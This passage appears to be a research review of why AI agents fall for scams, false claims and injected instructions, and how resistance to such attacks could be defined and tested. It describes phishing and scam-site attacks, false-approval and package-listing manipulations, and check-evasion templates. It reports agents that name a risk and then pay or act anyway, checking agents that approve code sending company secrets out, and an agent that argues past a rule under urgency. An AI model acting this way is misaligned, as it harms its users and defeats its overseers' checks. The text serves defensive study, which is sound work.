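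Limits on actions and information can't stop a fake login page when the user has asked the agent to log in, because the task requires a password. The agent has to check where the password is going. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents the official addresses and told them to verify each site. For most models, this reduced both leaks and failures to complete genuine logins when users had asked for a login.

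An agent that avoids a false page still has to find the real one. In another 768 scenarios, an email linked to a false login page, but the user had a real bill or account problem, and the correct address was in the agent's records. The best model logged in at the real site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases, and the worst never did. In the remaining cases, the agents either gave information to the attacker or left the user's problem unresolved.

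## Why agents go ahead with frauds they can recognise

Checking a page helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In one test, an agent was trying to book a rental on a site that required a $150 deposit, paid to a private owner through Zelle, a US payment service. According to the site, the deposit would not count towards the rental. The agent questioned the payment but still made it.

An agent may go along with a fraud because it missed the danger, or because it saw the danger and went ahead to finish the task. If agents miss the danger, they should rarely mention it before acting, and prompting them to look for it should stop most of them. If they see it but put the task first, they should often mention it and go ahead anyway, and they should do this more often when the task is more pressing, even if the danger stays the same.

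### Scam sites with a visible red flag

The rental site comes from *ScamWorld*, a November 2026 study that rebuilt 363 scam websites. Six current models ran as browser agents on these sites and on 53 legitimate ones, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Each task called for one final action, such as making a payment or entering a password. An agent counted as deceived if it took that action on a scam site, even if it warned the user afterwards.

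Many frauds become apparent only after the victim pays and the goods never arrive, so an agent can't detect them from the page alone. The researchers therefore made sure that every scam site displayed a red flag before the agent could take the final action. About half of the sites already had one, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest based on how that kind of fraud works. One investment site, for example, promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days.

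In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and decide whether it was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived while doing a task | Scam sites recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
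| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

A model's ability to recognise scams doesn't explain how often it fell for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised more scam sites than Claude Haiku 5.5 did, but fell for scams about twice as often. The models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. In 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45%), the agent had mentioned a specific risk on the site before taking the final action.

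These figures probably overstate the gap. When the researchers asked about a site, the models usually pointed to signs such as fake reviews and seals, but on a sample of 80 sites they explained how the fraud worked only 33% to 51% of the time. Some of these signs appeared only on the scam sites, which made the question easier.

Chance also plays a part, because each agent had only one attempt at each task. In a later test, the researchers told three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible. The overall deception rate changed by only 1 percentage point, but 77 of the 287 runs in which agents had been deceived became detections, and 61 detections became deceptions. Agents might therefore have spotted some of the frauds on a second try without being asked about scams.

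Suspicion of being tested seems to explain little of why agents went ahead. In the same experiment, leaving out every run that mentioned an evaluation changed no model's rate by more than 8 points, even though Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about being tested in 70% of its runs.

Older models showed a similar gap. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models on 328 risky situations. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a short description and 60% to 88% of the time when given a full record of an agent's actions. When acting in the same situations, they behaved safely less than 26% of the time. However, every case was risky, so a model could have scored perfectly on recognition by always answering yes. *ScamWorld* avoids this by including legitimate sites.

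### A request taken as permission

On a broader count, deceived agents expressed some concern in 354 runs, and in 317 of these they gave the user's request as a reason for going ahead. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. In 1,230 of 1,700 successful detections, the agents that stopped wrote that the request didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern, but some went ahead and others stopped.

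*ScamWorld* reports that agents treat the user's request as authorisation. This fits the idea that the task outweighed their concerns, but the reason an agent states may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Setting an explicit budget had no clear effect on whether agents went ahead after raising a concern.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) had already seen agents reason this way without any attacker, which they call *request-primacy*. When asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that this was unsafe and unrealistic, then wrote that it should proceed as requested. In another case, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure, recommended a safer one and then typed the insecure one. Shayegani and colleagues call this a *thought–action disconnect*, because the agent gave no reason for ignoring its own advice.

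A false approval can have a similar effect. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) studied a chain of agents that wrote, checked and released software. An outsider asked for code that would send the company's secrets to an outside address, falsely claiming that security had already approved the change. Some of the checking agents noticed what the code would send and approved it anyway, citing the false approval. Their task was to look for danger, so the task can't simply have outweighed the danger. They seem to have assumed that someone else had already dealt with it.

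One of the checkers blocked the code more often when asked to explain its assessment, but only when its instructions described it as the sole security check. These results come from small samples and older models, and Sidot's company sells security software for AI systems.

### Payments and passwords

Agents took the final action in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 23% of payment runs (328 of 1,433) and about 1% of runs that involved sensitive information (3 of 360).

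One likely reason is that agents can follow a simple rule for passwords, which is not to give them to a site they don't trust. Payments are harder because the user has often asked the agent to pay for something, and honest shops also ask for money. The agent has to judge whether the terms of each payment are acceptable.

Phishing studies with older models, such as the AgentBait tests of GPT-4o, found much more disclosure. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since the newer models in CredLeakBench also gave away account information. In a test by the password manager company 1Password, one of the most capable models then available opened a phishing link, took a password from the user's vault and typed it into a false login page.

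*ScamWorld*'s agents also relied on different clues, mainly what the pages said. They cited the web address alone in only 3.2% of their successful detections, and hiding the address made little difference. A good copy of a login page may have nothing wrong with its text, so the address can be the only clue. The 2% rate therefore doesn't show that newer agents are safe from phishing.

### What a one-sentence warning changed

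*ScamWorld* also tested adding one sentence to the end of each request, warning the agent that it might meet scam sites and should check sites before paying or giving out information. Across three models, the deception rate fell from about 25% to about 1%. The agents completed all 159 tasks on legitimate sites without the warning and 154 with it.

The warning's effect on legitimate purchases could matter more than it seems, because most sites are not scams. If 1 site in 100 were fraudulent, the warning would stop about 24 frauds and about 310 legitimate purchases in every 10,000 tasks. The warning might still be worthwhile, since an agent that stops can ask the user what to do.

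The warning worked on 130 of the 132 deceived runs in which the agent had already named a risk, and on 146 of the 155 in which it hadn't. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain the large effect, because an agent that has named a risk shouldn't need help to notice it. The warning also changed the task. The user now wanted the agent to check before paying, so going ahead despite a red flag no longer counted as doing what the user had asked.

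Where the warning appears also matters. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks whose danger is clear only when facts from different pages are combined. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for a pregnant woman. Her notes advise against water above 38°C, but the session is in a hot tub at 40°C.

Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the harmful action in 58% of runs when a sentence in the colleague's email stated the danger. When the user's instruction quoted the same sentence, the rate fell to 14%. The warning in *ScamWorld* may therefore have worked largely because it was part of the user's request.

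### Doubts that don't reach the final action

An agent can also continue with a course of action it doubts when no fraud is involved. *WebTrap* gave an agent invented histories of its own movements through folders. Some histories followed the correct path and others had entered a wrong branch. With longer histories, the agent was more likely to continue along either kind of path, which the paper calls *action inertia*. It was also more likely to judge that the path was wrong, even when the path was correct.

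The *WebTrap* attack succeeded in 55% of short web tasks and 71% of long ones. This fits the pattern, although longer tasks may differ in other ways. But inertia built up over many steps probably explains little of the *ScamWorld* results, where deceived agents took a median of only three actions.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to finding the point at which a doubt stops affecting what the agent does. They replayed runs by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash up to the last page before the harmful action, then made two identical copies of each run. One copy continued as normal, while the other first had to answer whether the action on the page should go ahead.

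With extended reasoning, the question reduced harmful actions only from 76% to 64%. Its effect depended on where the agent had read about the person at risk. The rate fell from 64% to 37% when that information was on the current page, but barely changed when it was in an earlier email, in which case the agent answered "stop" at most 14% of the time. Yet when shown all the pages together, the same model answered "stop" for more than 90% of the harmful tasks.

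Agents that answered "stop" at the last page mostly stopped. With the information on the current page, only 14 of 66 went ahead. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent usually failed to carry its judgement forward to the final page, rather than overriding it there.

Agents may go ahead partly because the software around the model discards its earlier reasoning. In *SEAM*, a model could not see its private reasoning from previous steps. One agent reasoned that it should not order a paraffin-based ointment for a man who smoked in bed, because of the fire risk, and ordered it three steps later. In *ScamWorld*, 220 of the deceived runs included a specific concern, and in 164 of these the concern appeared only in the private reasoning. If the software discarded this reasoning too, some agents may no longer have been able to see their concerns when they paid.

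### Does pursuing the task cause the gap?

*ScamWorld*'s comparison can't show why agents go ahead with frauds they can recognise. Asking the agent about fraud removed the task of buying something and also told it that the site might be a scam. Either change could have improved the agent's judgement.

A task can also narrow an agent's attention when it doesn't conflict with any other concern. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models descriptions of medical scans that showed a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening problem. The models mentioned the second problem in 8% to 53% of cases when told to assess the nodule in detail, and almost always when told to report all significant findings. Mentioning it would not have stopped a model from assessing the nodule, so the two did not conflict. The instruction to report all significant findings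 also named no particular danger, which makes it a better control than a question about scams.

Other evidence is mixed. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found that reminding household-robot agents that the people and animals in their images were living beings raised refusals from 27% to 37%, which suggests that the agents had not been considering the danger. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that refused to continue when it had no permitted way to finish its task. When urgency was added, it faced the same obstacle but argued its way around the rule. This suggests that the task can override the rule, though a single case is weak evidence.

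To settle the matter, researchers could vary the task and the agent's attention separately. They would pause each run at the payment page, as Zhou and colleagues did, and make four copies. The user would want the item in two copies, but in the other two would be comparing prices and wouldn't mind whether the order went through. All four agents could pay or cancel. One agent in each pair would first have to state who will receive the money and on what terms, which would draw its attention to the facts without suggesting fraud.

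| | No question | Question about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| User wants the item | A | B |
| User is comparing prices | C | D |

If agents pay more often in A than in C, wanting to complete the purchase contributes to the harm. If they also pay more often in B than in D, the task still leads them to pay after they have looked at the terms. If they instead pay equally often in B and D, the task mainly kept them from looking at the terms. In both cases the fraud exploits the agent's objective. But if agents pay equally often in A and C, and less often whenever they have to answer the question, they were careless, and the fraud didn't depend on their wanting to finish the purchase. Running the same four conditions on legitimate sites would show whether the question improved their judgement or just made them refuse more often.

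## Whether resistance to these attacks can be defined

Researchers need a standard for what a resistant agent would do, as well as experiments that can show why an agent paid a fraudster. One possible name for this standard is "objective-aware robustness", which would mean pursuing a goal competently while limiting the harm an adversary can cause through that pursuit. The phrase doesn't seem to have an established meaning.

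The nearest established term is *objective robustness*, but *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a different problem. An agent lacks objective robustness if it keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong objective, as the agent that followed the red blob did. Researchers now usually call this failure goal misgeneralisation. A shopping agent that pays a fraudster while trying to buy what its user asked for has the right objective throughout, so an agent could have perfect objective robustness and still be easy to exploit.

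There are at least three ways to define resistance to these attacks. A resistant agent might behave the same whatever an attacker does, keep its actions within the scope of the request, or limit how much its principal can lose to a stated set of attackers.

### Unchanged behaviour

Research on image recognition often treats robustness as insensitivity. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, distinguishes insensitivity to slight deviations in the data from performing well under a given level of uncertainty about the input. Insensitivity suits an image classifier, because changing a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog. For an agent with task g, the strictest version would be

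$$\pi(a \mid g, x) = \pi(a \mid g, x') \quad \text{for all attacker inputs } x \text{ and } x'$$

where π gives the probability of each action a. An agent meets this condition only if it ignores everything an attacker could influence. A booking agent would have to ignore reviews, since anyone can post one, and a tracking drone would have to ignore how big a person looks. But a review about failed brakes should change a booking if it is true, and a drone that doesn't respond to the person's movements isn't following anyone.

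Computer security has a related property for secrets, called *noninterference*. For an agent, it would mean that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, rejects this as too strong for useful agents. A calendar assistant, for example, violates noninterference whenever it answers a meeting request with its user's availability.

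Dongol's alternative is *relative security*. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and permission checks, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if anything it leaks could also be extracted from the reference agent. For example, an attacker's email might order the agent to send the user's calendar. If the agent obeys, it is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. If the agent also sends a password-reset code, it is not relatively secure, because the reference agent would not have revealed the code in response to a meeting request.

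This solves the calendar problem, but it doesn't define resistance to attacks that use the agent's objective. The reference agent ignores injected commands but still responds to evidence about its task. Both agents would reveal the calendar in response to a false meeting request, so comparing them would show no leak. Dongol also excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, and agents whose model chooses every step, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. A system that blocks every action would pass, so evaluators have to measure separately whether it completes its tasks.

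### Actions within the scope of the request

A definition based on scope allows the agent to respond to evidence but restricts what it may do. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions: commands must come from an authorised source, the agent must be allowed to pursue the overall task, each action must serve that task, and information must not cross permission boundaries.

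Some researchers argue that the content of an action can't show whether it is an attack. One of them went through all 45 injected tasks in two security benchmarks and, for each, found a routine situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application.

The scope definition works well for many attacks. For example, an agent that deletes a file when asked to summarise it has clearly gone out of scope. But an attacker can also cause harm through an action the user authorised.

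*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) provides a counterexample. A user asks a coding agent to add one software package, and the agent finds two candidates, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef was updated 14 months more recently and gets 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in its description that connreef's development has stopped and that poolwarden is its maintained successor, and the agent installs poolwarden.

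The user authorised the agent to install a package, and the agent was trying to choose a good one. The publisher used its own account, gave no commands and made a false claim only in its own listing. This kind of claim succeeded in 73% of 90 trials on gpt-oss-120b and in all 90 on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Without the false claim, the two models made no wrong choices in 180 trials. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) calls this weakness "selection hijacking", in which one false answer about a candidate leads the agent to act on the wrong item.

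A defender of the scope definition could reply that installing poolwarden doesn't really serve the user's task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves that judgement to an *oracle*, an idealised function that decides whether each action serves the objective. If the oracle has only the information the agent could have, it approves the installation. An oracle with accurate information about both packages rejects it, but would also reject any honest mistake, so the definition would no longer separate attacks from errors.

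Another problem with the formula in that paper is that the source of an instruction never affects the result. The formula requires every action to serve the user's objective. It also requires each instruction behind the action to come from an authenticated source, unless the action serves the objective. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets the second. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe website that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, but they also state that the purchase serves the task, so their formula would allow it.

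Experiments can't detect this kind of attack if they count an action as harmful only when it falls outside the task's permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) used this definition in tests of five small models on 128 scenarios with malicious instructions. The models carried out harmful actions in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions under broad permissions, depending on the model, and in none under permissions limited to the task. This is good evidence that the limits worked, but the study would not have counted a payment to a fraudulent shop during an authorised purchase as harmful.

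### A limit on the principal's loss

The remaining option is to measure what happens to the principal. An agent is resistant, on this definition, if it does well when nobody attacks and its principal's losses stay within a limit when somebody does:

$$V(\pi, \text{no attack}) \ge v \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(\pi, \nu) \ge -L \;\text{ for every attack } \nu \in N$$

V is the average value the principal gets from policy π, v is the minimum acceptable performance, L is the largest acceptable loss, and N is the set of attacks under consideration. An agent that does nothing meets the second condition but fails the first. The false claim about connreef counts as a successful attack to the extent that the user ends up with a worse package.

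McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the search for the best such agent as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies. The defender chooses a policy, and the attacker sees it and picks whichever attack serves the attacker best:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V(\pi, \nu)$$

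BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best replies to π. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the most harmful one.

A defender who prepares for the attacker's worst reply avoids an endless sequence of defences against particular attacks. This also prevents an attacker from pretending to use one method so that the defender adopts a policy that is weak against another. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) describes jailbreak conversations similarly, with the model committing to each reply and the attacker reading it before writing the next prompt.

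The game needs several inputs before anyone can solve it:

- **The principal's values.** How much is a finished task worth, and how bad is a stolen password?
- **The attacker's powers.** McMahan and colleagues allow an attacker to change the state of the world, what the agent observes, the action it takes or the reward it receives, but only within a stated set of feasible changes.
- **The attacker's aims.** A vandal wants the principal to lose as much as possible, while a thief wants money and may leave everything else alone.
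- **The environment.** This includes how actions lead to outcomes and what the agent can verify.

The set of feasible attacks also determines whether the limit concerns the agent's objective. If an attacker can replace the agent's actions, for example by jamming a drone's motors, much of the loss is unrelated to the objective. Excluding such attacks brings the definition closer to objective-aware robustness. Researchers could then apply the counterfactual test to the remaining attacks.

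### What can be computed

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the game with a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. The agent has 20 moves. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and 1 for each further move it stays there, and loses 20 points each time it enters a lava square. The shortest route takes 18 moves and earns 3 points.

The attacker can interfere only in two unguarded areas near the other corners. If the agent takes its usual route through one of them, the best attack on its observations lowers its score to −100, and the best attack on its actions lowers it to −160. The defence algorithm finds another 18-move route that passes between the two areas, so the agent still earns 3 points under the strongest attack.

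The defence did not lengthen the agent's route because an equally short safe route existed. If the attacker could interfere everywhere, no route would be safe. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even the best defence may be of little use against an attacker who is too powerful, and recommend better detection to limit what attackers can do.

An attacker can find the best attack on a fixed agent in time that grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy, provided that the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker can't alter them. Finding the best defence is much harder. If the attacker can falsify observations, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

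The defence becomes tractable when the agent can see the whole state of its environment and the attacker can't falsify what it sees. If the task also has a fixed number of steps, the defender can work backwards from the last one, finding the attacker's best reply to each possible action at each step and choosing the best action given those replies.

Browser agents rarely meet these conditions, because they can't see whether a shop is honest and the web is far too large to describe as a grid. For such agents, the game clearly defines "best defence" but gives no way to compute it. Testers can still look for strong attacks on a given agent, but the worst one they find shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

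### When a check is worth its cost

A small example shows how the definition works. An agent meets a series of web pages, and a fraction q of them are hostile. Completing a task on an honest page is worth 1 to the principal, acting on a hostile page costs 50, and leaving a page is worth 0. If the agent acts on every page without checking, its average value per page is

$$(1-q) \times 1 - 50q = 1 - 51q$$

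This is positive only if q is less than 1/51, or about 2%. If more pages than that are hostile, the principal would do better without the agent.

Now suppose that the agent can check each page first. The check costs 0.05 and catches 90% of hostile pages, which the agent then leaves. It never flags an honest page. The remaining 10% of hostile pages still cost 50 each, so the average becomes

$$(1-q) - 0.1 \times 50q - 0.05 = 0.95 - 6q$$

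This is positive if q is less than 0.95/6, or about 16%. The check allows the agent to work where hostile pages are eight times as common. But comparing the two formulas shows that checking is better than not checking only if more than about 1 page in 900 is hostile.

False alarms make the check less attractive. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of honest pages and the agent leaves them, the average value is

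$$(1-q)(1-f) - 5q - 0.05$$

When f is 10%, the upper limit falls only from 15.8% to 14.4%, but the point at which checking becomes worthwhile triples, from 0.11% to 0.33%. So false alarms matter most where attacks are rare.

| Share of hostile pages | No check | Check | Check with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
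| 5% | −1.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 20% | −9.20 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

In these figures, a false alarm counts as a lost task. If the agent could ask its user about a flagged page, a false alarm might cause only a short delay.

The calculation so far assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence. If they learn which pages the check misses and build only those, the check catches nothing and still reduces the payoff by 0.05. The upper limit then falls to 0.95/51, or about 1.9%, slightly worse than with no check. A catch rate measured on old attacks can therefore be very misleading about the worst case.

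Evading a check can also weaken an attack. Louck and colleagues built a check that looks for publishers making claims about rival packages, then told an attacking model how it worked. The model produced 30 templates, and 27 of them got past both this check and a second, simpler one every time. The researchers then tested 29 of the templates, which changed only 6 of 348 decisions, mostly because the wording that got through was too vague to persuade the agent, though a blunter or cleverer attacker might do better.

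The attacker's aims matter as much as its skill. Suppose that a thief spends 20 on each hostile page and gains 50 if it works, and can't predict which pages the agent will check. If the agent checks a fraction s of pages, the thief's average profit is

$$50(1 - 0.9s) - 20 = 30 - 45s$$

The thief loses money once the agent checks more than two-thirds of pages. An agent that publicly commits to checking that many would spend about 0.033 per page on checks and meet no profit-seeking thieves. But if it stopped checking because it no longer saw any attacks, the thieves would return. The commitment would not deter someone who only wanted to hurt the principal, and the agent would have to compare the average values again.

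### The case for coherence

The argument that a loss limit is a coherent property rests on four premises:

1. The principal can put a value on at least some outcomes.
2. Someone can state what the attackers can do.
3. Given these values, these powers and a model of the environment, every policy has an average result without an attack and a worst result under attack.
4. Policies that do equally well without an attack can differ in their worst results.

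The third premise follows from mathematics alone, as long as losses can't be infinite. The lava grid proves the fourth, because both routes earn 3 points without interference, but only one still earns 3 with it. If the first two premises also hold, a claim such as "this agent loses at most 5 per hostile page" is either true or false, and it can distinguish between equally capable agents. Most objections concern those two premises or whether the property is new.

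### Unclear and disputed objectives

The principal's true objective is often unknown, because behaviour alone can't reveal it and users rarely spell it out. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that people delegate in casual, ambiguous language and that reasonable people disagree about which actions are appropriate. Expressing how much authority a user has granted for an open-ended task is listed as an unsolved problem in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026).

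However, a loss limit doesn't require a complete description of what the principal wants. Someone who can't describe their ideal holiday can still say that losing $5,000 or a passport number would be bad. A limit on those losses is meaningful, though it doesn't cover an attack that merely makes the holiday worse.

More information about the principal's wishes can also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a message with one request that the principal had authorised and one that would send something to an outsider without approval. The rate of carrying out the unauthorised request was 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the principal added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Nobody was attacking these agents, so the experiment measured uncertainty about authority rather than resistance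 to attack.

When people disagree about what the agent should do, more information won't resolve the disagreement, so researchers would have to report a separate limit for each view of what counts as a loss.

### Every useful agent has a price

Any agent that responds to evidence can be exploited by someone able to forge that evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a version of this. Suppose that an action is appropriate in one situation and harmful in another, and that an attacker can make the second look exactly like the first. The agent must then act with the same probability in both, so

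$$P(\text{act when harmful}) + P(\text{refuse when appropriate}) = 1$$

An agent that can't tell a forged request from a genuine one will act on both at the same rate. If it never acts on the forged request, it also always refuses the genuine one, and if it acts half the time, it will fall for the forgery half the time and refuse the genuine request half the time.

This rules out perfect resistance, but a defense can meet a loss limit without being perfect. Similarly, manufacturers rate safes by how long they withstand particular tools, although any safe will open eventually. In the web page example, the checks reduce the average loss per hostile page from 50 to 5.05, including the cost of the check, as long as attackers can't tell which pages will get through.

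Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't prove that indistinguishable situations exist everywhere. In their attacks on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by quoting a forged message from the user. If the assistant could verify which messages came from the user, it could tell such a forgery from a real message.

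Verification helps only if it bears on the fact in question. Louck and colleagues attached a valid digital signature to the packages whose descriptions contained false claims, and the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 trials. The signature proved who had published the package but not whether the rival was still in development, which the agent needed to know. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

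### Choosing the attackers

A critic could say that the limit depends on an arbitrary choice of attackers, so a developer could choose weak ones and report an impressive result. Moving the unguarded areas in the lava grid could also make the safe route dangerous or the usual route safe.

All security claims depend on assumptions about the attacker, just as the results on reward poisoning depended on how far an attacker could change each reward. Some assumptions are better founded than others. Louck and colleagues' attacker can only read the public catalogue and write in its own listing. Anyone who registers as a publisher can do both, so a defence that fails against this attacker fails against a realistic one.

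Developers can also report limits for several sets of attackers, from people who can post a review to people who control a whole website. If one agent loses less than another against every set, it is more resistant on any reasonable view. If each loses less against some sets, there may be no fact about which is more resistant overall. This is a reason not to describe robustness with a single score, but not a reason against reporting the separate limits.

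Results can vary widely even when the attacker's powers stay the same. The false claims that Louck and colleagues tested succeeded in 91% of trials with software packages, pooled across two models, but in less than 7% when one of those models chose products by their displayed star rating. In the second case, the agent could see the rating it needed to make the choice. We may therefore learn little about one kind of task from a limit measured on another.

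### Attack, persuasion and bargaining

People also disagree about when persuasion becomes an attack. A publisher that praises its own package is advertising, and one that lies about a rival is doing something worse, but both are trying to influence the agent's choice.

Louck and colleagues propose a rule that partly separates attacks from legitimate claims. A publisher has *standing* to make claims about its own package but not about someone else's, unless the platform has given it that authority. A program can apply this rule without checking whether a claim is true. Their check flagged 6 of 645 honest pairs of listings. When it also removed the offending sentence, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections.

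The rule doesn't quite separate honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. One of the flagged packages, neo-async, describes itself as a faster replacement for the async package, which may be a fair and useful comparison. Like the requirement for corroboration of safety warnings, the rule can suppress true information. It also allows publishers to lie about their own products.

A loss limit doesn't require a line between attacks and legitimate influence, since it counts harm to the principal whatever we call the cause. Truthful advertising that leads to a better purchase isn't a loss. But the limit needs a baseline for measuring losses. Suppose an agent bargains with a seller and pays 90 for something worth 100 to its principal, when the seller would have accepted 70. The principal has gained 10 compared with no deal, but lost 20 compared with the best possible deal. Similarly, a victim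 of extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does better by giving in than by refusing, but worse than under fair cooperation.

For a false claim, the natural baseline is what the agent would have done without it, which a matched control can measure. Bargaining has no equally obvious baseline, because the seller's offer is part of the deal. The objection therefore partly succeeds for bargaining. The principal has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine whether a deal counts as a gain or a loss.

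### Is it just competence?

The property might also reduce to properties researchers already study. An agent with exactly the right objective and perfect judgement would not be fooled, so every successful attack would come from either a poorly specified objective or a lack of competence. Li and Zhao divide what they call action alignment into competence (accomplishing what the user intended), restraint (staying within the agent's authority) and resistance (not obeying an attacker). An agent that installs poolwarden stays within its authority and doesn't obey an attacker, so under their definition its mistake could count only as a failure of competence.

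Competence can't remove all the risk, because even an agent with perfect judgement can't distinguish two situations that give it the same evidence. It has to decide how often to act in such cases, and the right answer depends on how common the attackers are, what they want and how much harm each kind of error does. If we included this decision in "competence", competence would depend on a stated set of attackers, as the loss limit does.

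Ordinary competence tests are also a poor substitute for measuring losses under attack. Louck and colleagues had models choose a package by calling an installation tool. GPT-5.5 picked the attacker's package in none of 72 trials and Claude Opus 5 picked it in 43, though both are highly capable models. The researchers found that larger or newer models weren't consistently more resistant, but they didn't test the effect of size or recency separately.

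## How resistance is trained and tested

An agent that does nothing loses nothing, so a test of resistance has to score usefulness as well as harm. One good design gives the agent the same task in three settings. For the survey agent, these could be the ordinary survey, the survey with the false identity check, and the survey with a harmless pop-up in the same style, such as a notice about how long it takes. Different kinds of agent would behave like this:

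| Agent | Ordinary survey | False identity check | Harmless pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the attack | Finishes | Keeps the details private | Finishes |
| Falls for the attack | Finishes | Gives the details away | Finishes |
| Distrusts anything unusual | Finishes | Stops | Stops |
| Can't use the website | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A test with only the false identity check would give three of these four agents a perfect score.

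### Robots in rearranged rooms

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents sets of three scenes for robots. In one set, a user asks a robot to clear a desk. In the safe scene, the robot can pick up a book without causing any damage. In the trap scene, an attacker has put a heavy object on top of the book, and the object falls when the robot pulls the book away. The trap exploits the robot's objective, because clearing the desk causes the damage. In the "null-trap" scene, the heavy object stands beside the book. The attacker can move objects by up to half a metre but can't add any or change the user's request.

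The researchers ran each trap scene in simulation for 30 seconds without the robot, to check that nothing fell by itself. They then checked that the robot's usual action caused harm in the trap scene but not in the other two. Five volunteers also had to agree that the layout was plausible. The benchmark has 143 templates covering seven kinds of hazard. Some of these test dexterity more than foresight, such as one in which a bottle falls because the robot's grip is too shallow.

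Liu and colleagues tested five models that choose a robot's movements and two "world models", which also predict what will happen next. The models completed 80% to 96% of tasks in the safe scenes but caused harm in 79% to 93% of the trap scenes. The world models did no better than the others. People could easily see the hazards. Ten volunteers who looked at 30 of the scenes recognised 96% of the traps and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe scenes.

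Harm occurred in at most 1.4% of null-trap scenes, but a low rate was almost guaranteed because the researchers had kept only scenes in which the usual action was harmless. The robots' task completion rate in these scenes would be more informative, because it would show whether an unusual layout interfered with their performance.

As a defence, the researchers trained a vision-language model to predict an action's consequences from an image of the scene. This guard checks each action the robot proposes and blocks any it predicts will cause harm, so the robot has to plan again. The researchers compared it with guards without this training and with a robot model trained to behave defensively by itself.

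| Defence | Harm in trap scenes | Tasks completed in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model trained to be defensive, no guard | 49.3% | 37.9% |
| Untrained guard | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Untrained guard, told to reason about safety | 20.3% | 67.2% |
| Trained guard | 7.1% | 81.8% |

Training made the guard better on both measures, so it wasn't just blocking more actions. On physical robots, the trained guard reduced harm from 82.4% to 19.5% of trap scenes, while task completion in safe scenes hardly changed (59.0% without the guard, 58.3% with it). The guard did worst when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, where guarded robots still caused harm 35% to 50% of the time.

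The scores don't measure whether a guarded robot that avoids harm in a trap scene also completes its task. It may have moved the heavy object and cleared the desk, or it may have stopped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured task completion only in the safe scenes.

### When a weak agent looks secure

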